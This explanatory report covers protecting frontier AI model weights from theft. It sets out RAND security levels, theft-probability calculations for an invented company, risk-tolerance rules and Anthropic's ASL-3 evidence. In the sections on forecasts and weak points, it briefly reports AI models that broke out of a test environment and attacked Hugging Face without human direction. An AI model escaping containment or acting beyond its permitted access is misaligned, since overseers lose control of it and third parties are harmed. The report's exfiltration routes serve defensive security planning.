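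RAND's scale combines the two approaches, which seems the better arrangement. It defines each level by the attackers a developer must be able to stop, and lists the measures that would probably be needed at the time of writing. Google DeepMind uses the scale this way, adopting each level's goals but expecting the specific measures to change. The binding requirement should be to stop those attackers. The list should carry a date and a deadline for review, and a developer that departs from it should have to explain why its alternative stops the same attackers.

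### Requirements and recommendations

Only some of these tables make security a precondition. Anthropic's 2025 policy did so most clearly, but Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

The current policy recommends SL4, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to that level unilaterally because of its competitors. It has promised to delay development in some situations, depending on what those competitors do. Its unconditional plans are more modest. For new biological and chemical weapons, it will extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more of the likely routes to harm. For automated research, it promises security projects, detailed logging of AI development and public reports, but no particular level of protection for the weights.

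Google DeepMind also presents its levels as recommendations for frontier developers in general. It argues that one company's security does much less good if others don't match it.

OpenAI's framework is the firmest of the three companies' current documents, because its High controls and its halt at Critical are requirements. But if a model reaches High before the controls are ready, the framework bars its deployment without clearly requiring training to stop. The halt at Critical lasts only until OpenAI has specified a standard, and the framework sets no minimum for that standard. SL4, the only level in the current tables that should stop most state operations, is only a recommendation.

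## Estimating the probability that a model is stolen

A security requirement specifies which attackers a developer should be able to stop, but no defence stops them every time. A company at SL3 could still lose its weights to a criminal group. The compromise probability is the chance that a given class of attacker steals the weights within a stated period, such as 6% a year for OC3. Nobody can observe this probability directly, so a developer has to calculate it from smaller estimates.

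### From routes to a yearly figure

Tarnwick, the invented company, starts with OC3, the class that includes criminal groups and disgruntled employees. Its analysts expect one serious campaign a year from these attackers. A campaign here means a sustained effort by one group, which may try several ways in. The analysts then list the routes to the weights and estimate the chance that a campaign gets the whole file out by each one:

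- a stolen employee login, 2%
- software from a hacked supplier, 1%
- a bribed employee, 3%

Most routes have several steps, so the analysts estimate the chance that an attacker completes each step, given that they have completed the ones before it, and multiply these chances together. For the stolen login, they estimate a 40% chance of getting a login, a 25% chance of moving from there to the servers that hold the weights, and a 20% chance of copying the weights out before anyone notices. The chance of theft by this route is therefore 2%.

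A campaign fails only if every route fails. If the routes are independent, so that failing on one doesn't change the odds on the others, the chance that a campaign succeeds is:

1 − ∏(1 − p) = 1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 5.9%

Here p is the chance of success on each route, and ∏ means multiplying together the terms for all the routes. Adding the three chances would give 6%, which is close only because the chances are small. Five routes of 30% each would add up to an impossible 150%, while the formula gives 83%.

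To turn this into a probability over time, the analysts multiply the chance per campaign by the number of campaigns a year. The result, λ, is the yearly rate of successful thefts. If campaigns arrive at random and the rate stays constant, the chance of at least one theft in T years is:

1 − exp(−λT)

With an average of one campaign a year, λ is 0.059 and the chance of theft in a year is about 5.7%. This is slightly below 5.9% because campaigns arrive at random, so some years have none and others have two or more. Over the 21 months in which Tarnwick's weights are worth stealing, the chance is about 9.8%.

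The number of campaigns matters as much as the strength of the defences. Four campaigns a year would raise the yearly chance of theft to 21%, and one every five years would lower it to 1.2%. There is very little public evidence on how often such campaigns occur. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year across all their targets. If one in a hundred were aimed at Tarnwick, it would face one such campaign a year.

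Tarnwick would account for a second class of attacker by adding its rate of successful theft to λ. Suppose state agencies attack every other year and succeed 20% of the time. That adds 0.1 to λ, and the yearly chance of theft by anyone rises to about 14.7%.

Analysts of ordinary business risk work in much the same way. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) describes models that combine how often a loss happens with how large it is, and that treat a security control as reducing one or the other. This lets analysts compare controls. If Tarnwick lowered the bribery route's chance of success from 3% to 1%, the whole campaign's chance would fall from 5.9% to 4.0%. Closing the supplier route completely would lower it only to 4.9%.

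### RAND's feasibility scores

RAND's table of feasibility scores for its 38 methods of attack looks like a ready-made source of route probabilities. Each score, from 1 to 5, stands for a 20-point band of probability. A selection, with the scores turned back into percentages, looks like this:

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
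| Finding a less secure copy | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing an employee or winning one over | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting into a network with no outside connection | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Training an imitation on the model's answers (distillation) | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Military takeover of the site | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% |
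| Methods scored above 60%, out of 38 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 29 |

These percentages are much too high to use as the p in Tarnwick's formula. Putting the middle of each band into 1 − ∏(1 − p) gives an amateur with $1,000 a 99.9% chance of stealing the weights. Leaving out the 28 methods on which amateurs got the lowest score still gives 99%.

The explanation is that RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if the attacker then needed several other attacks to get them out. The scores are therefore closer to Tarnwick's 40% for stealing a login than to its 2% for the whole route. RAND also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only SL1 protection, plus any particular defence the method was aimed at. Each score is for the attacker in the class who is most capable at that method, and a single criminal group is unlikely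 to be the best in its class at both bribery and finding software flaws.

The scores also don't measure how often anyone attacks. Each score covers one operation against one target, and RAND pointed out that many attempts would make a success more likely.

To set the scores, RAND asked its experts for estimates, showed them draft scores and then brought them together in workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. The published scores are a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average. RAND overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when there were known cases of it.

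The experts agreed most about digital attacks and about the three weaker classes of attacker. They disagreed much more about physical break-ins, supply chains and human spies, and about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do. So the scores are least reliable for a state that uses human spies, which is one of the cases a developer of a very dangerous model would most want to estimate.

RAND thought its scores could well be too low, because some methods are unknown to the experts and attackers can combine known ones in creative ways. An attack may also seem out of reach because it needs a tool that costs $500,000 to develop, but a state that already has the tool can reuse it for very little. RAND also mostly assumed that the state was a foreign one working in secret, and a developer whose own government might try to take the weights has a harder problem.

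However, a frontier developer should be better protected than RAND's average victim. Tarnwick's analysts can still use the table to find routes they have missed and to rank them, but they would have to re-estimate the probabilities for their own systems.

They would also need a separate estimate for research ideas, because the experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even amateurs could well get them through employees. For weights, the 2024 table gives amateurs at most a 20% chance of having any success with bribery.

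### What a security level implies

Knowing that a developer has reached SL3 should tell us how likely an OC3 attacker is to succeed, but RAND's definition of SL3 uses only the word "likely", without giving a probability or a time period.

The way RAND chose its measures also leaves some risk. RAND generally added a defence against an attack method at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that method. A score of 1 can mean any chance of success up to 20%, so RAND might not have added a defence at a given level even when the method had a real chance of working. RAND did later adjust the lists on expert advice.

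*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) defines each security level for model weights as a 95% chance of withstanding an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal the weights in under two months. The forecast is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario about very fast AI progress.

One commenter on an online forum read SL5 differently, as an 80–90% chance that a top-priority state effort would fail to get the weights in two years. The chance of avoiding theft for one year is the square root of the chance for two, so the yearly chance of theft is between about 5% (1 − √0.9) and 11% (1 − √0.8).

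Whether the two readings agree depends on how often the state tries:

| Reading of SL5 | Chance of theft in one year | Chance of theft in two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% chance of resisting for two years | 5.1% | 10% |
| 80% chance of resisting for two years | 10.6% | 20% |
| 95% per attempt, one attempt a year | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| 95% per attempt, six attempts a year | 26.5% | 46% |

With one attempt a year, Dean's definition matches the better end of the commenter's range. With an attempt every two months, the developer has nearly an even chance of losing the weights within two years, even with SL5 security throughout. The last row assumes that attempts are independent, which is too simple. A state that has failed five times may have run out of ideas, or it may have learned where the weak point is.

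A second commenter thought even 80% was unattainable. In this commenter's view, no measures, including RAND's, could protect a file in daily use that well against such an effort for two years, and the only sure defence would be not to create the model. This disagreement, which no data can currently settle, means that "SL5" alone describes risk poorly. A security condition should state the assumed probability, the period, and the number of attempts.

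### Where the inputs come from

Break-in tests, or red-teaming, are the most direct evidence, because hired attackers try to break into the real system. But even if ten full campaigns in a row fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as 26% per campaign, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To show that it is no higher than 5.9%, Tarnwick would need about 50 failures in a row. At OC3's top budget of $1 million each, the campaigns would cost $50 million.

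Tests are better for measuring single steps of an attack. A team can send fake login pages to hundreds of employees and count how many type in their passwords. But it can't extort those employees or spend decades building access as a state can, so a developer has to ask experts about the steps it can't test.

Expert guesses can still be specific enough to be useful. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the staff with privileged access to research secrets at the leading US company are leaking them to China, based loosely on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. If the same rate held for people with access to weights, a group of 20 would have a 9.5% chance of including at least one spy. For the 300 employees who could read Tarnwick's stray copy, the chance would be 78%. The true rate could easily be several times higher or lower, but giving fewer people access would reduce the chance of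 including a spy in either case.

Incident records contain even less about theft. Huwyler sorted 133 AI incidents reported between May and November 2025 into nine categories. Misuse, unreliable outputs and supply-chain problems accounted for 124. The other six categories, one of which covers stolen models and other intellectual property, accounted for nine combined.

People in the field seem to agree that the evidence is thin. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. Sharing information about incidents came second in importance, and protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming came second on a separate list of the most cost-effective projects. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for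 Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and audits.

There are a few published forecasts of theft. In Dean's scenario, China steals the leading US company's best model in early 2027, but this is part of a storyline, not a probability estimate. Dean also polled security professionals at workshops and reports a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier US model before 2030. Dean takes this as a sign that current security is far from enough to stop a state.

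In May 2026, the Manifold prediction market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of its models…* stood at 41%. The question covers cyberattacks on Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic before 2027. Assuming seven months remained and the four companies faced equal risk, that is about 20% per company per year, counting only thefts that a company detects and discloses.

That seems too high, and the market was too small to put much weight on. An automated trader moved the price from 43.3% to 39.6% by betting 78 units of play money. The trader's own estimate was 18%, or about 8% per company per year.

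The other forecast is about a possible theft by AI models themselves. In September 2026, 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July 2026…* gave a 7% chance of confirmation that the OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face attack had taken any OpenAI weights. Like the Manifold question, this one is about what will become public, which may differ from what happened.

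### Weak points

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no theft of weights had been confirmed up to December 2025. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Suppose that four companies have each had weights worth stealing for three years, which makes 12 company-years. If each company's chance of theft were 6% a year, the chance of seeing no theft would be 48%. Even at 22% a year, it would be about 5%.

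The record also includes only thefts that someone noticed and disclosed. If half of all thefts stay hidden, the 22% becomes about 39%. RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions of this kind last for years before anyone discovers them. Criminals are more likely to reveal themselves by demanding a ransom or selling what they took. So the lack of confirmed thefts is some evidence that criminals haven't stolen a model, but very little evidence that states haven't. Outsiders have breached leading AI companies in other ways, including by infiltrating Microsoft's email systems, according to the same RAND report.

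Defences can also fail together. This matters little when combining Tarnwick's three routes. The chance per campaign could be as low as 3%, the figure for the largest route, if all three depended on the same flaw, and it can't be above 6% however they are related. Shared failures matter more when multiplying the steps within a route. Tarnwick got its 2% for one route by treating the login, the move to the servers and the copying as independent obstacles. If a campaign has a 5% chance of capturing an administrator's account that opens all three, the route's chance of success rises from 2% to 6.9%, and the campaign's from 5.9% to 10.6%. Before multiplying the probabilities, an analyst should therefore look for accounts, suppliers and people that several layers of defence share.

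The constant rate is also doubtful, because AI is improving attackers' tools. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had first broken out of a test environment, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, and they had no human attacker directing them. Defenders have these tools too, so the rate of theft won't necessarily rise. But if Tarnwick's rate doubled every year from its starting point of 0.059, the chance of theft over 21 months would be about 18% instead of 9.8%. (The formula still works for a changing rate if λT is replaced by the total of the rate over the period.)

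At least one of RAND's scores is already out of date. In 2024 its experts gave even the most capable states no more than a 60% chance of success with distillation, and most other attackers much less. In September 2026, eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reported that US agencies had accused six companies in China of using it on a large scale against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. RAND had listed distillation among seven methods that could change very quickly. Distillation produces an imitation of the model rather than a copy of its weights, and the imitation may lack some of the original's abilities. A developer has to decide whether its compromise probability includes distillation, since a cap on how fast data can leave the weight servers would do almost nothing to stop it.

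When the inputs are this uncertain, a range represents the estimate better than a single figure. The usual method is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws each input at random from its plausible range, calculates the probability of theft, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose Tarnwick's experts are 90% sure that the number of campaigns is between one every five years and five a year, and 90% sure that each has between a 2% and a 15% chance of success. If both inputs follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the median estimate is a 5% chance of theft a year, with a 90% range from about 1% to 31%.

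The average across all the draws is about 9%, which is higher than the median because the bad cases have much higher probabilities. If Tarnwick needs a single number, it should use this average because it accounts for the chance that its experts guessed too low.

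## Comparing theft risk with a tolerance

Before going ahead, a developer has to estimate both the chance of theft and its consequences, and decide how much risk to accept. A 6% chance of theft a year might be acceptable for a model that can only write marketing copy, but far too high for one that can design a pathogen.

The decision rule combines these judgements. For each class of attacker, the developer multiplies the yearly chance of theft by the chance that the theft leads to a catastrophe. It adds up the results and proceeds only if the sum is within the risk tolerance:

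p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … ≤ T

Here p is the chance that a class of attacker steals the weights in a year, h is the chance that a theft by that class leads to a catastrophe, and T is the tolerance.

### A worked example

Tarnwick, the invented company, counts any event that kills at least 1,000 people as a catastrophe. It will accept up to a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that a theft leads to one. After a round of security upgrades, its analysts repeat their estimates of routes and campaigns. They now estimate a 0.2% chance that criminals will steal the weights in a year, and a 6% chance that a hostile state will.

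| Attacker | Chance of theft in a year | Chance that the theft leads to catastrophe | Risk per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminals | 0.2% | 2% | 0.4 in 10,000 |
| A state | 6% | 0.5% | 3 in 10,000 |
| Total | | | 3.4 in 10,000 |

The total is more than three times the tolerance, so Tarnwick has to hold.

The chances of harm are invented, like the chances of theft. A real developer would have even less evidence for them, but it could at least break them into steps. Tarnwick's analysts think there is a 20% chance that a criminal gang would sell or publish the weights and that the weights would reach people who want to kill on a large scale. They give those people a 50% chance of trying and a 20% chance of succeeding if they try, so the overall chance is 2%. The state's figure is lower because the analysts expect a state to guard its copy. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe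 risk modelling in a similar way, as mapping the paths from hazard to harm and estimating how likely and how severe each one is. They found that current efforts to do this for AI are fragmented.

The analysts also need rules for what to count. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest borrowing the legal test of whether the harm would have happened without the model. Under this test, Tarnwick should leave an attack out of its sum if the attackers could have got the same help from a free public model. Tarnwick counts all later harm from a theft in the year the theft happened, because better security afterwards can't bring the weights back. A 12-month window would suit a company's business year, but it would miss harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

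### What would change the answer

The state accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total risk, so stopping criminals completely would still leave Tarnwick at 3 in 10,000. To meet the tolerance of 1 in 10,000 by improving security against the state alone, Tarnwick would have to cut the state's chance of theft from 6% to 1.2%. Criminals account for 0.4 in 10,000, which leaves 0.6 in 10,000 for the state, and dividing that by 0.5% gives 1.2%.

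Even SL5 might not achieve that. Under Dean's definition, a developer at SL5 could still have a 5% chance of losing its weights to each top-priority attempt by a state. With one attempt a year, Tarnwick's total would be 2.9 in 10,000. Tarnwick would pass only if such attempts happened no more than about once every four years.

The other option is a less capable model. If that made the chances of harm a tenth as large, the total would be 0.34 in 10,000, and Tarnwick could proceed with its current security. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, expect that capability will usually be the main thing developers can vary, because they have few ways to limit the most serious risks.

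Tarnwick would still have to hold if the chance of theft by the state were 2%, the analysts' low estimate, because the total would be 1.4 in 10,000, which is above the tolerance. But if the analysts have also overestimated the harm, and the chance of catastrophe after a state theft is 0.25%, the total falls to 0.9 in 10,000 and Tarnwick may proceed. Along with the total, Tarnwick's decision-makers should see that one large error would not change the decision but two could.

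### Four decisions from one rule

Tarnwick can use the same rule, with different inputs, to decide whether to start a training run, continue it, scale up to a larger model or release the result. Suppose it sets aside the dangerous model for now and plans a smaller one, which it expects to be a tenth as likely to cause harm. Halfway through the run, tests suggest that the true figure is a quarter.

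| Decision | Harm chances, compared with the larger model | Chance of theft by criminals / a state | Total per year | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start the smaller run | A tenth (forecast) | 0.2% / 6% | 0.34 in 10,000 | Proceed |
| Continue it | A quarter (tested) | 0.2% / 6% | 0.85 in 10,000 | Proceed |
| Scale up to the larger model | The same (forecast) | 0.2% / 6% | 3.4 in 10,000 | Hold |
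| Release the smaller model | A quarter (tested) | 0.4% / 12% | 1.7 in 10,000 | Hold |

The last row assumes that release doubles the chance of theft. Tarnwick may therefore finish and keep the smaller model, but it needs better security before releasing the model.

Two papers recommend repeated checks of this kind. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers review their risks before each major stage or investment. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting before pretraining, when a developer can only forecast what the model will be able to do, and continuing after deployment.

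The tolerance should stay a yearly rate even if a run lasts only three months. Otherwise Tarnwick could compare three months of risk from the larger model, about 0.85 in 10,000, with a full year's allowance and go ahead. Four such runs in a row would carry more than three times the risk allowed for the year.

### Who sets the tolerance

So far Tarnwick has chosen its own tolerance. This is a conflict of interest because the company pays for any delay, while people outside it would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues say regulators have the most legitimacy to set such limits. Campos and colleagues agree, if the regulators use a democratic process. They point to aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration decides how often catastrophic failures may occur.

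For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) questioned 166 experts in the autumn of 2024. Participants generally agreed that several kinds of stakeholder should set thresholds, and that neither companies nor governments should do it alone. Their view is compatible with a regulator making the final decision after public consultation, as US nuclear regulators have done. The survey is weaker evidence that thresholds are a good idea at all, because it didn't ask that directly.

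Without a limit from a regulator, companies choose their own. Campos and colleagues think each company should then publish its tolerance, consult the public and justify any large departure from other industries' norms. Existing frameworks do much less than this. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. Neither company gives a probability of such harm that it would accept, nor did any of the other ten companies whose frameworks Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

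The definition of harm matters as much as the probability. An attack that kills 200 people would count under xAI's definition but probably not under OpenAI's. The same stolen model is therefore more likely to cause a "catastrophe" under xAI's definition, and a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 would be stricter for xAI than for OpenAI.

### Limits in other industries

Regulators of other hazardous industries do publish numbers. Koessler and colleagues collected several:

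| Activity | Harm | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
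| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

Tarnwick's tolerance looks generous compared with these. It accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of at least 1,000 deaths, a level of risk that the UK regulator considers unacceptable for moving dangerous substances. The Swiss limit is 100,000 times stricter. If the tolerance were 1 in a million, even the model with a tenth of the harm chances would exceed it by a factor of 34.

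Between the UK's upper and lower limits, a company may operate but has to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Regulators call this level of risk "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer at 0.34 in 10,000 would be between the limits, so it would still have a duty to improve security even though its risk was below the upper limit.

Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries. Others have looked at the risks that people accept in everyday activities such as driving, and a few have weighed costs against benefits. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need cost-benefit analysis, because its benefits could be unlike those of any other industry. But the best precedent they found, in shipping, uses a ratio of benefit to risk taken from aviation and measures benefits by company revenue, which would miss much of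 the value of a scientific breakthrough. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) doubt that cost-benefit analysis suits decisions with so much uncertainty and so many harms that are hard to value in money.

Large benefits are also a weaker argument for a loose tolerance than they first appear, because a hold only delays those benefits, unless the security problem has no solution. If Tarnwick holds for six months to improve its security, society loses six months of the model's benefits and then gets the rest.

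A number borrowed from another industry must also be applied in the right unit. An aviation limit applies to each hour that each aircraft flies, so the total risk grows with the number of flights. If five AI developers each ran the full risk allowed by a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the public would face a risk of about 5 in 10,000. Caputo and colleagues argue that this problem applies to AI risk in general, because oversight tends to cover one company at a time while society bears the risk from all of them.

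Theft is also only one way a model could cause a catastrophe. US rocket regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a launch, and later replaced these with a combined limit of about 100 in a million. Similarly, a regulator that would accept a total risk of 1 in 10,000 from a developer would have to allot only part of it to theft, leaving room for misuse by customers and for models acting on their own. Campos and colleagues call this a risk budget. If theft got a third of the budget, Tarnwick's limit would be 0.33 in 10,000, and the model at 0.34 would slightly exceed it.

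### The objection that the numbers are falsely precise

No one can estimate these risks precisely enough to tell 0.33 in 10,000 from 0.34, because every input to Tarnwick's calculation is partly a guess, and multiplying guesses doesn't make them more accurate. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores are easy to compare and add up but can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Koessler and colleagues consider the unreliability of the estimates the main argument against relying on risk thresholds. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers. Tarnwick probably lacks information it needs to estimate its largest number, the 6% for a state.

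Guesses are also easy to adjust. An analyst with a launch waiting could use the low estimate for theft by a state, halve the harm that follows and get 0.9 in 10,000. Each change would be defensible. Or the analyst could leave the state out, arguing that it already has weapons, and get 0.4 in 10,000. Koessler and colleagues note that calculations like these can give a convenient answer "an added veneer of plausibility". Participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues shared this worry and thought companies might underestimate risks unintentionally.

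The main reply is that a developer still has to make the same judgements without numbers, and they are harder to see. Google DeepMind, for example, recommends SL2 for a model that helps amateurs make known weapons. Suppose that criminals have a 20% chance a year of stealing such a model from a company at SL2, and that the tolerance is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. The recommendation then makes sense only if fewer than 1 in 2,000 of those thefts would lead to a catastrophe. Both the 20% and the tolerance are made up, but a biosecurity expert could say whether 1 in 2,000 sounds right, and would find it much harder to dispute a bare statement that SL2 is appropriate.

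Wording is also no harder to adjust than numbers. Anthropic excluded more insiders from its ASL-3 standard in May 2025 by changing the wording, and Tarnwick's analyst could do the same by deleting a row. The US standards agency NIST, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, advises developers to stop when "catastrophic risks are present" until they can manage those risks sufficiently. Taken literally, that might rule out every frontier model, so in practice someone has to decide how large a risk must be before it counts as present.

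This reply shows that levels don't avoid the problem, but it doesn't make the numbers better. If managers treat a bad estimate as a measurement, it can do more damage than admitting that the risk is unknown. Some harms also fit the formula poorly. If a state stole a model that automates research and gained a lasting military advantage, people would disagree about whether that was a catastrophe, let alone how likely it was. Caputo and colleagues recommend numerical estimates where modelling is possible and systematic scenarios where the error bars would be too wide.

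A developer can make its risk estimates harder to manipulate. It can settle the attacker classes, the definition of catastrophe and the method before estimating begins. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate stages of an attack. Tarnwick could have one group estimate the chances of theft and another the harm, with neither seeing the total. It could also leave a safety margin below the tolerance, as Barrett and colleagues advise for models whose abilities may surprise their developers. A margin makes small errors less important, but an analyst who wants to pass can still aim for the lower limit.

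### Levels for daily decisions, numbers to test them

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies decide mainly by capability thresholds, because companies can test what a model does more reliably than they can estimate the risk it poses. Companies would use risk estimates to help set those thresholds.

For theft, this means solving the formula in advance. Campos and colleagues point out that tolerance, capability and protection are linked, so that fixing any two determines the third. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 and criminals at 0.2%, Tarnwick can work out how secure each kind of model has to be against a state:

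| Harm chances, compared with the larger model | Highest acceptable chance of theft by a state, per year |
| --- | --- |
| A tenth | 19% |
| A quarter | 7.2% |
| The same | 1.2% |

Tarnwick's security team then chooses the level of protection that should achieve each figure. Day to day, staff check only which row a checkpoint belongs in and whether the matching protection is in place, so nobody has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe just before a launch, when they would be most tempted to adjust the estimate.

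The analysts redo the calculation once a year and after any important news. Suppose a break-in at another company suggests that states are attacking twice as often as Tarnwick thought. Its 6% estimate then rises to about 12%, and the model in the middle row no longer passes, although neither the model nor the defences have changed. A developer that used levels alone could easily miss this.

The hybrid seems better than either method by itself, but Koessler and colleagues propose a loose version, in which risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A company whose estimate was over the limit could still keep its capability threshold because it doubted the estimate or valued the model's benefits. That is reasonable advice for a regulator that is still learning, but it comes close to permitting a company under commercial pressure to ignore any inconvenient result.

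A one-sided rule would close most of this gap. The required security level could rise as soon as the estimated risk was too high, but it could fall only after outsiders had checked the inputs to the estimate. The estimates can't settle close cases, so those need separate treatment. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could require a company to notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto the decision. Tarnwick could notify one of them whenever plausible inputs give totals on both sides of the tolerance. This would apply to its larger model, because the total could be as low as 0.9 in 10,000, and Tarnwick would wait until the board or regulator had decided.

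## Showing what security has been achieved

Tarnwick, the invented company, estimated that a hostile state had a 6% chance a year of stealing its weights. That estimate assumes that Tarnwick's defences work as designed. If they don't, the true chance could be several times higher, and Tarnwick might go ahead with a model it should have held back. A developer therefore needs evidence of how its defences perform, because a list of what it has installed doesn't show how well they work.

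### From installed controls to failed attacks

Suppose Tarnwick requires two people to approve any access to the weights. An auditor confirms that the approval software is running and that staff use it. But every night the backup system copies the weights through an automated account that needs no approval. A thief who takes over that account can easily steal the weights, even though the entry on Tarnwick's list is accurate.

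To show that an attacker would fail, Tarnwick also has to show that the control covers every copy and every account, that it works on ordinary days as well as on audit day, and that attackers can't get around it. Inventories and access logs help show coverage and daily operation, but someone has to attack the control to find out whether attackers can get around it.

The most useful test attacks produce a measurement. Tarnwick could put a dummy file the size of its weights on the same servers and hire testers to steal it, without warning the security staff. If the file is two terabytes and the servers can send out at most 10 megabits a second, copying it would take 18.5 days. Testers caught after two days would have about a tenth of the file, and a tenth of the real weights would not be a working model. At 1 gigabit a second, they would have the whole file in about four and a half hours.

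A good test result still depends on assumptions. A thief who first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size needs only 4.6 days, and one who finds a connection that the cap doesn't cover can ignore the cap. The testers might run out of time before they find that connection. So Tarnwick also needs to explain why its defences should hold, with an argument that other people can check for gaps.

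### Anthropic's procedure

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic set out how it would argue that it had achieved a given level of security. To meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, the company had to show that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal model weights.

The company would start with a threat model, which sets out who might attack, what they would want and how they might get it. Anthropic suggested using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The company would then match its defences to those threats, following established security frameworks and extending them where necessary. The defences would have to cover access to the weights, the software and hardware used to build models, and monitoring, including traps for intruders.

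Anthropic also expected independent experts to check the threat model, auditors to test whether a sample of the controls worked in practice, and respected red-teamers to attack the company regularly and broadly. It had to document how its models would meet the same criteria on a partner's systems, because a cloud company that runs the model for customers also has the weights, and they could be stolen from there.

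Staff would collect all this in a Safeguards Report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The report had to make a positive case that the standard was met, so a weak case failed even if nobody had found a flaw. Before going ahead, the two decision-makers had to share the report, any feedback and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. They also had to review and renew their approval at least once a year.

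Other developers could copy most of this procedure, but its requirement for audits is too weak. Anthropic had only to "develop plans" for audits and red-teaming, so in principle it could meet the security standard before any tester had finished work. Its deployment standard was stricter, requiring red-teaming to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model.

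Testers can try many jailbreaks in the time one realistic break-in takes, which may explain some of the difference. But Anthropic had set a stricter test for jailbreaks, which it can patch, than for weight theft, which it can't reverse.

### The ASL-3 activation of May 2025

Anthropic first activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but it couldn't rule that out and wanted to start improving the safeguards before a model clearly needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these protections.

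| Criterion | What Anthropic reported | What it did not publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat modelling | Six routes of attack, which it reviewed with outside partners and explored in red-team exercises | Which of the simulated attacks succeeded |
| Security frameworks | More than 100 new controls, and 5.2% of staff in security or related roles | How many exceptions to the controls remained |
| Audits | Four security certifications, penetration tests and an outside review of its early designs | The findings, and how many it had fixed |
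| Third-party environments | A requirement that partners have equivalent controls | Any test of the partners' controls |

Two of the new controls directly address theft. An employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. It called these limits "preliminary", and by its own account they were not yet low enough in May 2025 to make undetected theft very difficult, though it expected them to become so over time. Anthropic didn't publish the limits, so outsiders can't repeat Tarnwick's 18.5-day calculation for Claude.

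Anthropic was also still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls. Every large company has some, and Tarnwick's backup account is one, but a single exception would be enough to let an attacker around the controls. The certifications don't settle whether a developer's models are secure, because existing standards don't sufficiently cover who can access checkpoints, which are portable copies of the model, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*.

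Comparing Anthropic's 2025 account with its earlier plans doesn't help much. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to give researchers tools that didn't expose the weights directly, and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. The 2025 account mentions bait in general, but not fake weights or the researcher tools. Anthropic described only some of its controls, so it may well have had both.

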